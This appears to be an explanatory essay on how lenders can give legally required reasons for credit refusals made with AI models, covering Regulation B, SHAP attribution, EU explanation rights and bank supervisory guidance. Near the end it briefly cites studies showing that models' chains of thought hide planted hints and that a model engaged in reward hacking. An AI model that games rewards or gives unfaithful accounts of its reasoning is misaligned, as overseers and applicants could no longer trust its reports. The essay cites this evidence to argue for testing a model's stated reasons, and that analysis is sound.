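A lender must give specific reasons. Under the passage of Regulation B quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a forum for bankers, it can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score. It also can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form. For example, under the form's instructions, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

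The lender must also disclose a reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". If a missing comma in the income figure caused a refusal, the lender would have to say so in the notice, and citing late payments instead would break the rule, however plausible that sounded. The lender would do better to fix the prompt and reconsider the application.

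### Turning SHAP scores into reasons

A lender can get from SHAP scores to a notice in five steps:

1. Choose a group of reference applicants and calculate the refused applicant's scores against them.
2. Drop the fields that helped the applicant.
3. Add together the scores of fields that record much the same thing.
4. Rank the results and keep the top four at most.
5. Replace each field's name with a phrase the applicant will understand.

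The commentary was written for scorecards, which give points for each factor, and doesn't mention SHAP, but it offers two choices for the first step. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 140 points.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
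|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 40 | 65 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Debt | 30 | 50 | 20 | 48 | 18 |
| Late payments | 35 | 52 | 17 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 105 | 167 | 62 | 143 | 38 |

Credit history ranks first among the reasons under one method and last under the other, and both methods are acceptable. With 21 fields, the choice of method could determine which reasons the applicant sees. The second comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

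On a scorecard, the points for one factor don't depend on the others, so the shortfalls are exactly the Shapley values, apart from the sign. SHAP therefore reproduces either accepted method if the lender uses the matching reference group. This is a good argument for SHAP, but it doesn't fully apply to a language model, which has no separate score for each factor. Debt may count for more when income is low, for example. The commentary accepts other methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it isn't clear how a lender would show this for a language model.

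The later steps can also go wrong. Suppose an application has three fields for late payments, covering the past month, year and five years, and each scores 0.05. Four other fields score 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06. Unless the lender adds the three together, late payments won't appear in the notice, even though their total of 0.15 is the largest. If the lender groups fields too broadly, it repeats the mistake about bank references. And if the fourth and fifth scores are nearly equal, random variation in the model's output may decide which one appears in the notice.

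FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) describes validating an explanation technique's reliability in the context where the lender uses it. A lender that tested SHAP on its conventional credit model would have to test it again on a language model.

It's also unclear which part of the commentary covers a language model. Regulation B treats any method that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", which may include a model not trained on past loans. In a judgmental system, the reasons must come from the factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but there may be no such person when a model decides. If a model scores the application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must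 come from both stages.

A lender also can't give a credit bureau's reasons in place of its own. If the prompt includes a bureau's credit score, a separate law may require the lender to disclose the key factors that lowered that score. Under the CFPB commentary, disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the bureau's score and the lender has to explain its own decision.

### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

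The CFPB used to explain how these rules applied to AI. In circular 2022-03, summarized in Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. In circular 2023-03, it warned that lenders using AI often couldn't rely on the sample form's checklist, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

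The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and lists them on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) quotes the agency as calling the withdrawals "not necessarily final". But the agency is not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

This has a limited effect because a circular only interprets the regulation. The requirements for specific and accurate reasons, and the warning about ticking the closest box, are in Regulation B and its official commentary. But lenders and applicants have lost a regulator's plain statement that using an opaque model doesn't excuse a lender from those requirements. NCLC (2025), from the National Consumer Law Center, explains how consumer lawyers can still use the old documents in court.

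Regulation B has also changed. Two organizations sued the CFPB in October 2026 for eliminating or narrowing three of the regulation's protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In August 2026, the regulation still included the sample refusal form, with its list of principal reasons, according to CustomsMobile.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

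European law gives people a right to ask for an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

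The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that its methods were trade secrets.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

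The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The car loan lender could write, "With a debt ratio of 25 percent instead of 40, you would have qualified." A SHAP table would probably not be intelligible enough, but a short account of the main factors might be acceptable. An untested self-explanation would be a poor choice, because the court asked about the principles *actually* applied.

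Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk and that have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

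Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't depend on the decision being fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer relied on the model's score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Its wording also emphasizes the system's role more than Regulation B does, so a lender might have to disclose that its loan officers almost never overrule the model, which no attribution score would show.

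The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so applicants may have to wait for it too.

### When might supervisors accept a weaker explanation?

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands a model well enough to rely on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation methods in their September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

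| Limitation | What could happen at a lender |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The scores point to late payments, but the model relied on debt |
| Instability and sensitivity | A trivial change to an application produces a different list of reasons |
| Inability to generalize | An explanation that holds for salaried applicants fails for the self-employed |
| No ground truth | Two methods disagree, and nobody has the correct scores to settle it |
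| Misleading interpretations | A sensible account of income and debt conceals the use of race |

They give a similar warning about chains of thought.

Under existing guidelines for banks, a complex model that makes important decisions gets a high risk rating, which brings more demanding checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. The rules for models that banks buy from vendors vary widely. The US guidance then in force let a bank rely more on testing how outputs respond to inputs, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, the UAE standard would exclude every commercial language model.

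Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that fall short of the normal standard of explanation. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and the shortfall in explanation would have to be small. How much risk the use carries would also count. In return, the bank would need safeguards, such as:

- frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, including tests by outsiders
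- continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions
- for uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, a plan for dropping the model quickly

Supervisors are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, since a model that understates risk would let the bank hold too little. They could allow complex models for only some kinds of loan, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement below the standard formula's result. Under the international Basel III rules, the floor is 72.5 percent, so if the formula gives risk-weighted assets of $100 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion.

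The proposal is reasonable for a model that predicts better. The language models that AlMarri and colleagues tested on LendingClub loans predicted worse than LightGBM, so they would fail the first condition. The safeguards also protect the bank more than the applicant. Consistency tests can show that a model refuses the same person every time, but not why. Regulation B makes no exception for models that are accurate but hard to explain.

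### The US guidance of 2026

US banking agencies have since moved toward fewer explicit demands. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of models. This guidance, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, contains almost nothing about explanation. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one option for validating a model when examining its theory is impractical. Under the guidance, banks should understand the models they buy, although vendors may withhold the code, data or method. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

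A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". So a bank's LightGBM credit model is covered, but a language model doing the same job apparently is not, even though it is harder to explain. The footnote leaves the bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many AI concerns themselves.

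The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's handbook on the subject. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2021 edition of the handbook had called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The bulletin also announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

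In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The title reflects a recent executive order that changed the government's term for what most people call AI. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, and it lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review. The OCC advises matching controls to the harm a system could do rather than to its technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

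Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of an AI use. Other factors include the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse a decision. According to the framework, AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties but may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework doesn't set enforceable standards or create new expectations for banks.

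Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this leaves borrowers unprotected. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already provides much of that guarantee. Audits would add more, because applicants usually can't find out whether the reason they were given is false.

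State-supervised banks are affected too. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners.

### Can current methods meet these rules?

In *Position* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu review six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and argue that current methods systematically fail to supply the required explanations when firms apply them to language models. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". In their view, firms need either fundamental advances in interpreting these models or limits on where they use them.

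One of their arguments is that the computation needed for exact SHAP scores doubles with every token, which makes them impossible to calculate for all but short prompts. But Regulation B requires lenders to report factors rather than tokens, and a loan application may have only 21 factors. It doesn't require exact scores either, and a lender can afford to estimate them by sampling for a refused mortgage, though perhaps not for every small loan.

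Guo and colleagues also object that LIME gives different rankings when an analyst repeats it on the same input. This is a problem for a notice, but using more altered copies of the input reduces it.

Their evidence on chains of thought comes from the 2023 hint test by Turpin and colleagues and from Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment. Reasoning models have since disclosed planted hints more often, but the evidence is still a strong argument against copying a model's own account into a notice. It doesn't count against giving a reason that the lender has tested by changing the application.

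Guo and colleagues make a stronger case about the rule that a lender may not leave out a principal reason. A lender can easily find one factor that changed the decision, but it is hard to show that nothing else mattered as much, especially if the model's input also included a letter or a year of bank transactions. Correlated fields or a poor choice of reference applicants can hide a factor. The regulation doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

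The law firm Debevoise takes the opposite view in Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). It distinguishes five kinds of explainability:

| Kind | What it explains |
|---|---|
| Process | What the AI did and what people did |
| Design | The model's purpose, training and main features |
| Data | The data used to train and run the model |
| Model | The internal mechanisms that produced the output |
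| Rationale | The factors that mattered most to the decision |

Debevoise argues that ECOA requires only the last, and that nobody could provide the fourth for a human decision either. A loan officer doesn't know exactly how much each fact counted, or whether worries about the economy played a part. The firm concludes that most decisions by generative AI can already be explained as well as we expect people to explain theirs.

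The wording of Regulation B supports much of this, since a lender needn't describe how a factor worked or what happened inside the model. The European court likewise didn't ask for a formula or a full technical description. Neither law requires a model to be "explainable" in the sense that somebody can trace a prediction through billions of weights.

But identifying the main factors is the difficult part, and Debevoise largely assumes it can be done. The firm imagines a résumé-scoring tool that could name "the two factors that weighed most heavily" and asks how this differs from a human reviewer. Yet the firm has already conceded that a language model's account of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". The main factors would have to be found another way, such as with attribution scores or by testing changes to the input, neither of which Debevoise discusses. Its conclusion may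 be right, but only for a lender that does this extra work.

The comparison with people also has limits. The commentary ties the reasons for a human decision to the factors the person actually reviewed, but for a scoring system it explicitly forbids leaving out a principal reason. A lender whose model counts as a scoring system therefore can't excuse an omission by saying that loan officers also forget reasons. A faulty model can also give thousands of applicants the same false reason, while a loan officer's mistakes affect fewer people.

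The model is easier to hold to account than a loan officer in one respect, because a lender can run a refused application many times with and without the late payments, while a loan officer would remember the case. If the refusals continue at the same rate, late payments were probably not a principal reason, and the lender should investigate before sending a notice that names them. Current methods can probably support the short list of reasons that Regulation B requires when an application has a few clear fields. Their support is much less certain when the model reads long documents, because the lender may not know which facts to test.
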